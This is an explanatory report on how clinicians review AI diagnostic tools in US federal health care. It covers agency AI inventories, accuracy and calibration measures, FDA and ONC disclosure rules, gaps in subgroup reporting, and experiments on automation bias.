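# Human review of AI-assisted diagnosis in US federal health care and its effect on unequal access

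## Where AI enters diagnosis in federal health care

The United States government runs several of the country's largest health systems, and clinicians in them now use artificial intelligence (AI) to read medical images, estimate patients' risk of disease and write up appointments. To keep the software's mistakes from doing harm, the agencies depend on human review, meaning a clinician's check of an AI output before or after it affects a patient's care. In early 2026 a Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) spokesman told Nextgov/FCW that clinicians use AI only for support and that staff always make the decisions about care (*VA's latest AI inventory includes new suicide, EHR-focused use cases*).

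That assurance applies to federal patients, who differ in age, sex, race, income and distance from a hospital. An AI tool may serve some of them better than others, even when a clinician reviews its output.

### Who delivers the care and who pays for it

Three federal systems employ clinicians and run their own hospitals and clinics. VA's health care arm, the Veterans Health Administration, has the most facilities. It reports 1,380, including 170 medical centers, for more than 9.1 million enrolled veterans. Most of its patients are men, and many are old.

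The Military Health System covers service members, military retirees and their families through a benefit called TRICARE. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), it covers about 9.4 million people and has 601 military hospitals and clinics, all under the Defense Health Agency (DHA). The primer also quotes the Pentagon's estimate that the system buys more than 65 percent of its patients' care from outside providers.

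Outside care is even more common among patients who are not currently serving in the military. *Absolute and relative morbidity burdens attributable to various illnesses and injuries* (2026), an analysis of 6.2 million such patients, found that roughly 70 percent of those under 65 and 91 percent of those 65 and over saw only civilian providers in 2025. The group was 57 percent female, and nearly a quarter were children, so software in a military clinic has to work for patients whom a veterans' hospital rarely or never treats.

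The Indian Health Service (IHS), part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), serves American Indians and Alaska Natives. About 14,000 IHS employees deliver care alongside Tribal and urban Indian organizations. Tribes run many of the facilities, so IHS disclosures about its own AI may not apply to the AI used there.

Medicare, by contrast, is federal insurance for people who are 65 or older or have a disability, and it pays private hospitals and doctors instead of employing them. The two kinds of program overlap because many military retirees must enroll in Medicare to keep their TRICARE coverage, which then pays costs that Medicare doesn't cover. When a 70-year-old retired sergeant sees a civilian radiologist, the civilian hospital chooses the AI, and the federal government influences that care through payment and civil-rights rules. In a VA hospital, the government buys the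 software, employs the clinician who checks it and writes the policy on checking.

### What the software hands to the clinician

"AI-assisted diagnosis" covers tools that do quite different things. It helps to sort them by what the clinician receives, because that determines what there is to check.

Computer-aided detection software marks suspected abnormalities on an image or live video. VA uses a device of this kind to point out possible growths during colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. The clinician can judge a marked spot at once. An abnormality that the software misses is harder to notice because nothing on the screen draws attention to it.

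Triage software changes the order in which a radiologist reads scans. It might move a head scan with a suspected bleed from fortieth in the queue to first. The radiologist still reads every scan eventually, so a wrong ranking causes delay. A patient whose bleed the software missed may wait hours behind people who are less ill.

A risk score uses a patient's record to estimate what will happen to that patient. VA has two well-known examples, STORM and REACH VET. STORM, the Stratification Tool for Opioid Risk Mitigation, identifies veterans at high risk of overdose or suicide so that care teams can intervene. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reports VA's statement that use of the tool is associated with a 22 percent decrease in mortality. That effect, whatever its exact size, comes from both the score and the care teams' response. REACH VET, launched in 2017, identifies veterans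 in the top 0.1 percent of suicide risk. Nextgov/FCW reports that VA released a second version in 2025 with new risk factors, including military sexual trauma. Checking a score takes longer than checking a mark because the clinician has to review the chart and judge whether the score makes sense for that patient.

Some software makes a diagnosis without a specialist. The Food and Drug Administration authorized the first such product, IDx-DR, in 2018. It grades photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease, and a human reviews the result only if someone decides to check it. It is hard to tell from public documents how widely federal hospitals use such tools. Opening remarks at a September 2025 congressional hearing credited VA with AI that creates "summary diagnostic reports", which could mean diagnoses or only drafts of them.

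The fastest-growing type of AI tool drafts the clinical note. An "ambient scribe" records the conversation between patient and clinician, with the patient's consent, and turns it into a structured note. Eilers's *Ambient AI Scribe Gives Veterans More Face Time, Less Screen Time* reports that providers at VA's hospital system in the Ozarks review, edit and approve each draft before it enters the record. Forty-six providers there have used the tool for more than 22,600 notes since March 2026, an average of nearly 500 drafts each to review. Across VA, more than 12,000 providers now use such tools, the department's acting AI chief said in a September 2026 interview for MeriTalk's *VA AI Chief*.

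An AI scribe doesn't make diagnoses, but its notes can affect them. If a draft omits chest pain that a patient mentioned in passing, and the clinician signs it, the next doctor to open the record won't see that symptom there. General-purpose chat tools, which generate text but were not built for clinical work, pose the same risk. The VA Office of Inspector General, the department's independent watchdog, notes that VA provides two of them, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, for work that may involve patient information.

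### How much AI the agencies report

Most federal agencies must publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses. VA released its 2025 edition at the end of January 2026, and as of early December 2026 it is the newest available. It has 367 entries:

| Stage | Entries |
|---|---|
| Deployed | 138 |
| Pilot | 21 |
| Pre-deployment (in development or on order) | 136 |
| Retired | 72 |
| Total | 367 |

Of VA's 367 AI uses, 159 were running in any form, counting pilots, and VA had already abandoned 72. By MeriTalk's tally, 107 of the 159 are in health and medicine. Press accounts have often misread the total. Military Times wrote of 367 uses "operating across the agency", and GovCIO Media & Research's *VA Expands AI Footprint With 367 Use Cases Across Enterprise* called all of them active. The total was fewer than 230 in 2024, but Nextgov/FCW found that the number in operation rose only from 130 that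 year to 138 in 2025.

VA classed 215 of the 367 entries as high-impact, the federal policy term for AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights, safety or access to services. Only 159 entries were deployed or in pilot, so at least 56 of the high-impact ones were retired or not yet in use.

Even so, VA accounts for almost half of the federal AI uses classed as high-impact. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) counts 3,611 entries across the government, 445 of them high-impact. HHS, the parent of both Medicare and the IHS, reported 447 uses. It classed two of them as high-impact, according to AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an outside reconstruction from the government's data file. Some of that difference surely comes from VA running hospitals while most of HHS does not, but the counts don't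 show how much comes from the two departments applying the label differently.

There are other reasons to treat the inventory as a rough guide. It lists uses of AI without showing how widely each is used, so the ambient scribe, with its 12,000 providers, can appear as a single entry, just like a model on trial in one clinic. The Office of Management and Budget's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) lets agencies report commercial off-the-shelf tools in consolidated form. VA's strategy, *Building the Future* (2025), allows local sites to use approved tools that headquarters cannot yet supply, provided they register their pilots centrally, so the inventory can miss pilots that sites don't register. GAO (2025), the audit office of Congress, told a House subcommittee in September 2025, four months before the January release, that VA had still not carried out a recommendation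 to update its AI inventory.

The military publishes much less, because the reporting rules exempt the Pentagon. The fullest public figure comes from an internal count in January 2024, which found more than 120 active AI projects in military medicine, including image processing for radiology and predictive models for mental health, according to the Defense Health Agency's *2024 Lays the Foundation for Using Artificial Intelligence in Military Medicine* (2025). The same account describes an exercise later that year in which more than 200 clinicians and analysts tested three large language models, the kind of AI behind chat tools, for weaknesses in summarizing clinical notes and giving medical advice. They logged over 800 findings of possible bias or vulnerability. Those models are long out of date, and the number of findings depends on how hard people looked, but the exercise shows that the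 agency knew of these risks before it bought an AI scribe.

The military has since bought an AI scribe, which listens to visits and drafts the clinical notes. The Defense Health Agency's *Ambient listening to support warfighters* (2026) describes a six-week pilot at four hospitals and clinics in late 2025, open to about 400 providers, and a worldwide rollout in 2026. Providers reported spending much less time on notes, and patients liked the eye contact. The agency does not report how many errors the drafts contained, either overall or for any group of patients. As a safeguard, providers must review each draft, edit it if necessary and approve it, the agency's chief health informatics officer said in GovCIO Media & Research's *Pentagon Rolls Out AI Medical Scribe in Clinical Care*.

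The Indian Health Service (IHS) discloses the least about clinical use, and its disclosures are not entirely consistent. Its *Artificial Intelligence Disclosure* limits the agency's AI to "limited, non-clinical administrative contexts" such as correspondence and scheduling. Yet its chief information security officer, Benjamin Koshy, has described plans to record and transcribe patient visits as the agency brings in a new electronic health record. He told an audience that included MeriTalk that the doctor will read the AI's note, accept it and sign it. Perhaps the notice covers only current use, while Koshy was describing future use. If so, the IHS will need to revise the notice when the first AI scribe goes live, because a note of a medical visit is a clinical document.

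### Measuring accuracy

Judging whether any of these tools works, or works equally well for everyone, requires a few standard measures. In a hypothetical example, an AI examines scans from 1,000 people, 100 of whom have a disease.

| | Has the disease | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI flags the scan | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| AI does not flag it | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

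Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test correctly identifies, here 80 of 100, or 80 percent. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it correctly clears, here 810 of 900, or 90 percent.

Sensitivity and specificity both depend on a threshold that somebody chooses. Most diagnostic software produces a number for each scan and flags the scan if the number is above the threshold. If the hospital lowers the threshold, the AI might catch 90 of the 100 sick people but also flag 180 healthy ones, which raises sensitivity to 90 percent and lowers specificity to 80 percent. The choice of threshold often depends on staff time. REACH VET's cutoff at the top 0.1 percent keeps the list short enough for clinicians to contact everyone on it, but leaves out many veterans with a real but lower risk.

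In the table, a clinician checking the AI's 170 flags would find that 80 are right, a little under half. If the disease were rarer, with 10 cases per 1,000 people, and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, the AI would flag 8 sick people and 99 healthy ones, so only about one flag in thirteen would be right. A clinician who reviewed these flags all day would mostly be dismissing false alarms, even though the software is no worse than before.

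Risk scores also need a measure of calibration, which is how closely predicted risks match the rates at which the predicted events occur. If a score gives 200 patients a 5 percent risk of some event, about 10 of them should have it. A score can be well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated for every group of patients. Suppose the 200 patients are 100 men and 100 women, and 2 of the men and 8 of the women have the event. The total is 10, as predicted, but the score put the men's risk at more than double their actual rate and understated the women's risk. These errors appear only in the separate results for each group.

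### A gap in accuracy and a gap in care

A performance gap is a difference between patient groups in the diagnostic accuracy of the AI alone, the clinician alone or the two together. An access gap is a difference between groups in who receives a test, follow-up or treatment they need. People tend to call both "bias", though the remedies have little in common.

A 68-year-old veteran who used to smoke might have an early lung cancer that nobody knows about. For it to be treated early, a primary care clinician has to offer him a screening scan, and he has to get to the scanner. The software or the radiologist has to spot the small shadow on the image, and the radiologist has to judge that it is worth pursuing. Then somebody has to act on the report and arrange a biopsy, and a surgeon has to operate while the tumor is still small. An access gap can arise at any of these steps except the reading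 of the image by the software and the radiologist, which is the only place a performance gap can arise.

Suppose 100 veterans with undiagnosed cancer live near a medical center and 100 live hours away, and the AI and radiologist together find 80 percent of the cancers they see in either group. If 90 of the nearby veterans are scanned but only 50 of the distant ones are, the hospital finds 72 cancers in the first group and 40 in the second. An audit of the scans would show equal accuracy for both groups because it would leave out the veterans who were never scanned. Better software would not help those veterans much either. Even if every scan were read perfectly, the hospital would find 90 cancers in the nearby group and 50 in the distant one.

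An AI can also have a performance gap without causing an access gap. Suppose all 200 veterans have the scan, and the AI marks 90 of the 100 cancers in one group and 70 of the 100 in the other, perhaps because its developers had fewer images of people like those in the second group. If the radiologist reads every scan in full and finds all 40 cancers the AI missed, and everyone goes on to surgery, no patient loses care because of the 20-percentage-point performance gap. But equal access now depends entirely on the radiologist. If he starts skipping unmarked scans, 10 patients in the first group and 30 in the second will go untreated, and the performance gap will have become an access gap.

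## How clinicians check an AI output

Whether a radiologist finds the cancers that the software missed depends a good deal on whether she sees the AI's marks before reaching her own view. Some hospitals show the marks only afterward, and others show them from the start. With a few tools, no clinician looks at most of the images.

All of these count as human review, but they catch different mistakes. The AI in the earlier example examines scans from 1,000 people, 100 of whom have a disease. It misses the disease in 20 of those 100 and raises 90 false alarms.

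### What the clinician sees, and when

In the most cautious arrangement, the clinician reads the scan unaided, records a finding and only then turns on the AI's marks. By then she has looked at every area the AI might mark, so she can judge a false alarm quickly. She has also had a fair chance of finding the 20 cases the AI missed, because no marks drew her attention elsewhere.

Suppose she too would find 80 of the 100 cases on her own. If her misses were unrelated to the AI's, only about 4 cases would be missed by both. The real number is likely to be higher, because a faint tumor is hard for both people and software to detect. If they both miss the same 12 cases, comparing the two readings can find at most 88. The second look can also do harm if she drops a correct finding because the AI didn't mark it. The hospital can count how often this happens because it has her first answer on record.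 The main drawback is the time she spends looking at every scan twice.

Showing the AI's marks from the start is quicker than showing them later. In a colonoscopy it is also hard to avoid, because the doctor steers the camera and judges the video at the same time. She can dismiss a false mark after a closer look, but she will reliably find an unmarked growth only if she searches as hard as she would without the software.

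The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, distinguishes two kinds of error in its guidance on decision support software (FDA, 2026). A clinician makes an error of commission when she follows incorrect advice, and an error of omission when she fails to act because nothing prompted her. Both can come from automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion despite evidence against it. Researchers have measured this bias in experiments with clinicians. Reading the image unaided first protects better against errors of omission, because the clinician has searched the whole image before seeing the AI's marks.

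Another limit of live imaging arises before the AI produces any output. In thyroid ultrasound, the operator selects the images that the AI receives, as Li and Wang (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*. Similarly, if the camera in a bowel exam never passes behind a fold, neither the doctor nor the software has a picture of any growth there, and checking the AI's marks won't reveal it.

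With triage software, a radiologist can correct the AI's mistake about a scan when she reads it, but she can't undo the delay it caused. Suppose each head scan takes ten minutes to read, and a man with a bleed is twentieth in order of arrival. If the AI misses his bleed and moves ten later scans ahead of his, she reaches him 100 minutes later than she would have without the software. She then makes the right diagnosis, so an audit that compared her reports with the true diagnoses would not detect the delay. The hospital would also have to compare waiting times.

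Tools that work without a specialist, such as the IDx-DR software for diabetic eye disease, can leave clinicians the least to check. In the example of 1,000 people, a specialist who sees only the patients the tool refers would see 170 and could clear all 90 false alarms. The other 830 would go home, including 20 who have the disease, so sensitivity would stay at 80 percent even if the specialist never made a mistake. To find missed cases, someone has to review images that the tool passed as healthy. A random 100 of the 830 would include only two or three missed cases, which is enough to show that misses happen but far too few to tell whether the tool misses disease more often in one group of patients.

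When the AI output is a draft, the sources a clinician can check it against vary. After an office visit, she relies mainly on her memory. Because an invented symptom appears on the page, it is easier to notice than one the draft leaves out, especially if she has seen five more patients before she opens the note.

A radiologist checking an AI-drafted report also has the image, and it matters whether she has read it before she sees the draft. Hartsock, Koutsoubis and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI in Radiology*, describe models that write a report directly from the image, most of them for chest X-rays because large collections of X-rays paired with reports exist. A radiologist who edits such a draft may see the AI's conclusion before she has formed her own, as she does when AI marks on an image are visible from the start. Other software only summarizes findings the radiologist has already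 made, and FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements on it when the summary is a proposal for her to revise and finalize. FDA does regulate software as a device if it analyzes the image to produce the findings.

### When review raises accuracy and when it lowers it

A clinician who checks an AI can correct its mistakes, but she can also overrule it when it is right. Whether the check helps depends on the balance between the two. For a question with a right and a wrong answer, the accuracy of the AI and clinician together is

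a·k + (1 − a)·c

where a is the chance that the AI is right, k is the chance that the clinician keeps a right output, and c is the chance that she corrects a wrong one.

Suppose an AI is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, and the clinician who reviews its outputs keeps 97 percent of the right ones and corrects 40 percent of the wrong ones. She corrects 40 of the AI's 100 errors and leaves the other 60 in place, but she also changes 27 right answers to wrong ones. Her review therefore adds 13 right answers overall, which raises accuracy from 90 percent to 91.3 percent.

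Small changes in her habits, or in the AI, can wipe out that gain:

| AI alone (a) | Right outputs kept (k) | Wrong outputs corrected (c) | AI and clinician together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.40 | 0.913 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.900 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.895 |
| 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.850 |
| 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.40 | 0.953 |

A clinician who approves every output neither corrects errors nor adds any, so accuracy stays at the AI's 90 percent. If a clinician keeps 95 percent of the right outputs instead of 97, she spoils 45 answers in every 1,000 cases while correcting 40, and patients as a whole would do slightly better without her review. A clinician who ignores the AI and is right 85 percent of the time, whether or not the AI is right, lowers accuracy to 85 percent.

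The last row pairs the clinician from the first row with a better AI, which makes only 30 errors in 1,000 cases. She corrects 12 of those errors but changes 29 of the AI's 970 right answers to wrong ones, so her review lowers accuracy from 97 percent to about 95 percent.

In general, review raises accuracy only if the clinician corrects more errors than she introduces, that is, if (1 − a)·c is greater than a·(1 − k). When the AI is right nine times out of ten, it gives nine right answers for every wrong one, so a clinician who wrongly overrules 3 percent of the right answers has to correct more than 27 percent of the wrong ones to raise accuracy. With the habits in the first row, her review stops raising accuracy once the AI is right more than about 93 percent of the time, though she might well change those habits and overrule the AI less often as it improved.

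The value of c is probably lower than the clinician's accuracy when she works alone, because the AI's errors probably include many of the hardest cases and she sees them with a wrong answer already on the screen. It also depends on how the tool is used. When an autonomous tool sends a patient home, c is zero for that patient, however good the specialist is.

The formula also weights a missed cancer and a false alarm equally. Suppose the specialist who sees only the 170 referred patients keeps 97 percent of the correct flags and clears 40 percent of the false ones. She clears 36 false alarms, which raises overall accuracy from 89 percent to about 92. But she also dismisses two or three people who have the disease, so the number of sick people found falls from 80 to about 78. Whether that is an improvement depends on the disease. Because a, k and c can all differ between patient groups, review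 can help one group without helping another.

### The legal test for a recommendation that clinicians can check

Clinicians are more likely to catch an AI tool's wrong outputs, without rejecting correct ones, if they know what the tool based its answer on and where it tends to fail. Under federal law, their ability to check this also helps determine whether FDA regulates the tool.

The 21st Century Cures Act, enacted in December 2016, took some medical software out of the legal definition of a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's guidance on where the line falls. Software for health care professionals is exempt only if it meets four conditions:

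1. It does not acquire, process or analyze a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a laboratory test or sensor.
2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. Its purpose includes enabling the professional to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

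Under the first condition, software that analyzes medical images to find or diagnose disease is a device, no matter how well it explains its results. This includes software that marks colonoscopy images, triages head scans or grades retinal photographs. The fourth condition matters for software that uses the patient's chart, for example to calculate a risk score or suggest treatments.

How FDA treats software that advises clinicians can depend on how quickly they must act. For example, FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements on software that predicts a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same software predicted an event in the next 24 hours, FDA would regulate it. The agency reasons that a clinician facing an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation, and that automation bias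 increases under such pressure.

For software that leaves clinicians time to review its output, FDA recommends explaining in plain language whom the tool is for, what information it uses and how it was developed and tested. Clinicians should be able to judge whether the data used to develop and test it resemble their own patients, including by sex, ethnicity and location. They should also be told which patient groups the tool hasn't been tested on and where its performance varies widely between groups. The output should flag missing or corrupted data for the individual patient. For example, a veteran's VA chart may lack the results of blood tests done at a civilian hospital, which could make a risk score unreliable.

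One FDA example of a tool that fails the test is hypothetical software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram, using the patient's record and the radiologist's written report. The developer trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites, and the clinician has plenty of time. FDA would still treat it as a device. The clinician can't tell which information from the record the software used or which variables most influenced its recommendation. She also doesn't know how the training and test cases were spread across sites, breast densities and ethnic groups, so she can't judge whether the results would hold for her patients.

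A tool that fails the test isn't banned but comes under FDA's oversight, where other requirements apply. Passing doesn't prove that clinicians review the tool's output, because the test is based on what the software is intended to enable. FDA says that some developers may need usability testing to check whether their design works, but its guidance is not binding and developers may take another approach. Under FDA's recommendations, most of the background information can go in the product's labeling, which a busy clinician may never open, and only the details about the individual patient have to appear in the output itself.

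### The disclosure rule for electronic health records

Another federal rule has made similar information available through the patient's electronic record. It comes from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the part of HHS that certifies record software. Hospitals and doctors who treat Medicare patients need certified software to avoid payment cuts under Medicare's incentive programs, so ONC's requirements affect most US hospitals and doctors. In 2024, 99 percent of hospitals and 91 percent of physicians reported having certified software, according to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026).

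The HTI-1 rule gave developers of this software until the end of 2024 to supply "source attributes", a set of facts about each decision support tool. The attributes listed in the *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), from the health technology association HIMSS, include the tool's developer and funding source, its intended and out-of-scope uses, its use of demographic data, and descriptions of the data used to train and test it. The rule also called for developers of predictive tools to describe how they had tried to make each tool fair and how they had tested it for fairness. People in the industry call such a disclosure a model card. Developers could provide it through a link or menu instead of showing it on the same screen as the prediction.

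In December 2025, a year after that deadline, ONC proposed to "fully remove" the model card requirement. The change was part of *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, a plan to remove 34 of the 60 certification criteria and revise seven. The plan drew more than 6,400 public comments, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. The American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the decision support requirements unchanged.

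ONC's final rule, published on October 28, 2026, removes 14 certification criteria instead of the 34 it had proposed, but it still eliminates the entire model card. According to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026), developers no longer have to provide the source attributes, let users view and edit them, or manage the risks of predictive tools. The old requirements remain in the regulations until the changes take effect on December 28, 2026.

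ONC's *HTI-5 Final Rule* presents the changes as a way to cut developers' costs and support innovation. National Law Review reports that ONC also relied on developers' accounts that most clinical users had not engaged with the disclosures. Those accounts may well be right, since a busy doctor has little reason to follow a link to a description of training data, but developers had an interest in no longer having to produce the disclosures. The number of doctors who open a model card is also a poor measure of its usefulness, because a hospital committee that reads it once, before buying the tool, can protect every patient whose care the tool would have affected.

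Hospitals and clinicians objected that the change leaves them to vet the AI themselves, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026). They can still ask developers for the same information in their contracts. VA's size puts it in a strong position to insist on this, but a small rural hospital that treats Medicare patients probably has to accept what the developer offers. ONC has left open whether it will return to AI oversight in its next rule, HTI-6, which it could propose before the end of 2026.

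### Published results by patient group

FDA's recommendations on what to tell clinicians are meant for software that isn't regulated as a device, so they don't cover the tools that read images. A hospital that wants to know how well one of these tools works for women or for Black patients can check the product's labeling, the summary FDA publishes when it authorizes a device, and any studies in medical journals. Often, none of these sources includes that information.

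The largest count, *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025), covers the public summaries of 691 AI devices cleared between 1995 and July 2023. Only 60 summaries (8.7 percent) gave separate results for any patient groups. Forty-nine broke results down by sex, 37 by age, 17 by race or ethnicity, and one by skin tone.

The share of summaries that included results by group rose from 2.5 percent before 2021 to 19.3 percent from 2021 on. Only 24 percent of summaries gave overall sensitivity and 22 percent gave overall specificity, so many lacked the figures needed to compare a group's results with the overall results.

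This is partly because 668 of the 691 devices reached the market through a process called 510(k), in which the maker shows that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The process does not require independent clinical evidence for every new device. The studies that makers did describe were often small, with a median of 300 patients among the summaries that gave a number. Suppose 45 of the 300 belong to a minority group and 15 of those have the disease. One more missed case would lower the group's measured sensitivity by almost 7 percentage points, so a published figure would be very unreliable.

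Newer devices come with more information about who took part in the studies. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) covers the 168 devices that FDA authorized in 2024. The summaries gave the patients' sex for 43.5 percent of devices and their race or ethnicity for 15.5 percent. An earlier review had found race or ethnicity in 3.6 percent of summaries through 2023. But these figures count descriptions of the patients, which are less useful than results for each group. A summary can state that 12 percent of the patients were Black without stating whether the device missed tumors more often in Black patients than in others.

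FDA may have seen results by group that it did not publish, since manufacturers submit more than the agency makes public. Lui and Wang (2026), in *The fairness paradox in public regulatory summaries*, caution that a gap in a summary does not establish that reviewers ignored the question. But that makes little difference to a clinician who can't see the results herself.

Journal articles fill only some of the gaps. Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, collected 545 studies that tested commercial radiology products on patients. Only 77 reported both the number of patients in each demographic group and the product's results for them, and only eight did so for race or ethnicity. Unlike Lin and colleagues, they found no clear improvement in reporting over time. Both findings can be true, because Lin and colleagues'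 finding concerns summaries written for FDA, while this one concerns journal articles about products sold in the United States or Europe.

When results by group are missing, a high overall sensitivity can hide poor performance in one group. Walston and colleagues work through an example for a chest X-ray product whose sensitivity averaged 84 percent across the studies they collected. Women made up 47 percent of the patients. Among 100 people with the disease, 47 of them women, the software would miss 16. If all 16 were women, it would find 31 of the 47, a sensitivity of 66 percent, and every case among the men. This is the worst possible result for women at that average, and no one has measured a gap of that size for the product. The possible gap is larger for smaller groups. Asian patients made up about 14 percent of a typical dataset, so the software could in principle miss every sick Asian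 patient and still score 84 percent overall.

A hospital could test the software on its own patients, but it would need a lot of them. Walston and colleagues estimate that a tuberculosis study would need about 1,400 men and 1,400 women to measure the software's sensitivity for each sex to within 5 percentage points. They assume that one patient in ten has the disease and that the software finds about 90 percent of cases. By this kind of estimate, 14 of the 21 tuberculosis datasets they examined may be too small. A rarer disease would require even more patients, and a small clinic might never see enough to run the test.

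## When clinicians accept wrong outputs or reject right ones

Experiments can show whether clinicians correct more of an AI's errors than they introduce. Researchers give clinicians AI advice on cases with a known answer and record how they respond. In many of these experiments, the researchers planted the errors themselves, which makes automation bias easy to measure but doesn't show how often it harms patients.

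### Planted errors in medical images

In an experiment published in 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was the work of a new AI product. In fact the researchers had simulated the AI. They made the first ten suggestions correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 wrong. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of studies on AI and clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

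| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced radiologists were least swayed by wrong suggestions, but even they read fewer than half of those mammograms correctly. Their accuracy was compared with that on mammograms with a correct suggestion, so part of each drop may come from losing good advice rather than following bad advice. In a simulated study of 223 health professionals, wrong advice pushed accuracy well below an unaided baseline, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education.

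Software can also mislead a reader by leaving a cancer unmarked. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71 percent unaided and 39 percent with the AI. The sample was small, and the researchers had deliberately filled the test set with AI errors. Still, the result fits the worry that readers search unmarked areas less carefully.

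Showing clinicians why an AI reached its answer may not stop them from accepting wrong outputs. Jabbour and colleagues tested such explanations in a randomized study of written cases, published in JAMA in 2023, using a model they had deliberately biased. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions, the biased advice lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

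Clinicians may defer to human experts about as much as they defer to AI. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice and attributed it to either an AI or a human expert. The physicians' accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases.

### Wrong advice from language models

More recent experiments have used large language models, whose advice comes as fluent text. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomized trial run in Pakistan in mid-2025, 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, and about 70 percent did, according to NEJM Clinician. Half the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half,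 the researchers planted serious errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

Physicians given unaltered advice scored 84.9 percent on diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3 percent, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The second group's average includes three cases in which the advice was sound. If that group did as well as the first on those three, it scored about 28 points lower on the others. Every physician had taken the course, so training did not prevent the harm, but the trial cannot show whether training reduced it.

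*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that used the AI's natural errors rather than planted ones. Forty-six physicians in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for 736 decisions in all. They answered alone, then saw an answer from CORA, an AI system that cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports, and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8 percent to 82.6 percent. Physicians changed 110 wrong answers to right ones and 23 right answers to wrong ones.

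In 48 decisions, the physician was initially right and CORA was wrong. She kept her answer in 31 of them. She did so in 23 of the 25 cases where she thought CORA's citations did not support its answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where she thought they did. Citations are supposed to help clinicians catch wrong answers, but here they seem to have made some wrong answers more convincing. These numbers are small, however, and the wrong answers with plausible citations may have been harder to recognize even without the citations.

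### From experiments to patients

These figures do not show how often clinicians go wrong in practice. Dratsch and colleagues made 30 percent of the AI suggestions in their test wrong, which Sánchez considers far above the error rate of systems in clinical use. The least experienced radiologists were right about 62 percent of the time across those 40 mammograms. If they behaved the same way with an AI that was wrong in 2 percent of cases, they would be right about 78.5 percent of the time, barely below their score on the mammograms where the suggestion was correct.

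Clinicians in practice might behave differently from the volunteers in these experiments. A radiologist who has seen 200 good suggestions in a row has more reason to trust the next one than a radiologist who has seen ten, so she could be more likely to miss a rare error. But she is also responsible for a real patient, which the volunteers were not, and that could make her more careful. It is hard to know which effect is larger.

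Live care also introduces errors that don't appear in stored cases. Li and Wang describe an experiment by Edström and colleagues in which 20 operators used ultrasound to examine the same five patients for thyroid nodules, with help from an AI called S-Detect. The operators' biopsy recommendations were correct 69.8 percent of the time before they saw the AI's result and 69.2 percent afterward. The AI's accuracy ranged from 40 to 100 percent (two to five of the five patients) depending on who was scanning. Five patients are too few to judge the product, but an operator whose poor image caused the AI's mistake is in a poor position to notice it.

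Evidence from real deployments is mixed. In a study of an AI system in African primary care by Agweyu and colleagues, 67 of 115 actively harmful recommendations reached the final clinical record (cited in Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026, *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*). *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomized trial with real patients, found no detectable difference between the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help and the notes of those who did not. This is good evidence that physicians did not copy the chatbot wholesale, but weaker evidence about how they handled its errors, because a comparison of all the notes might well miss a few cases in which they followed a wrong assessment.

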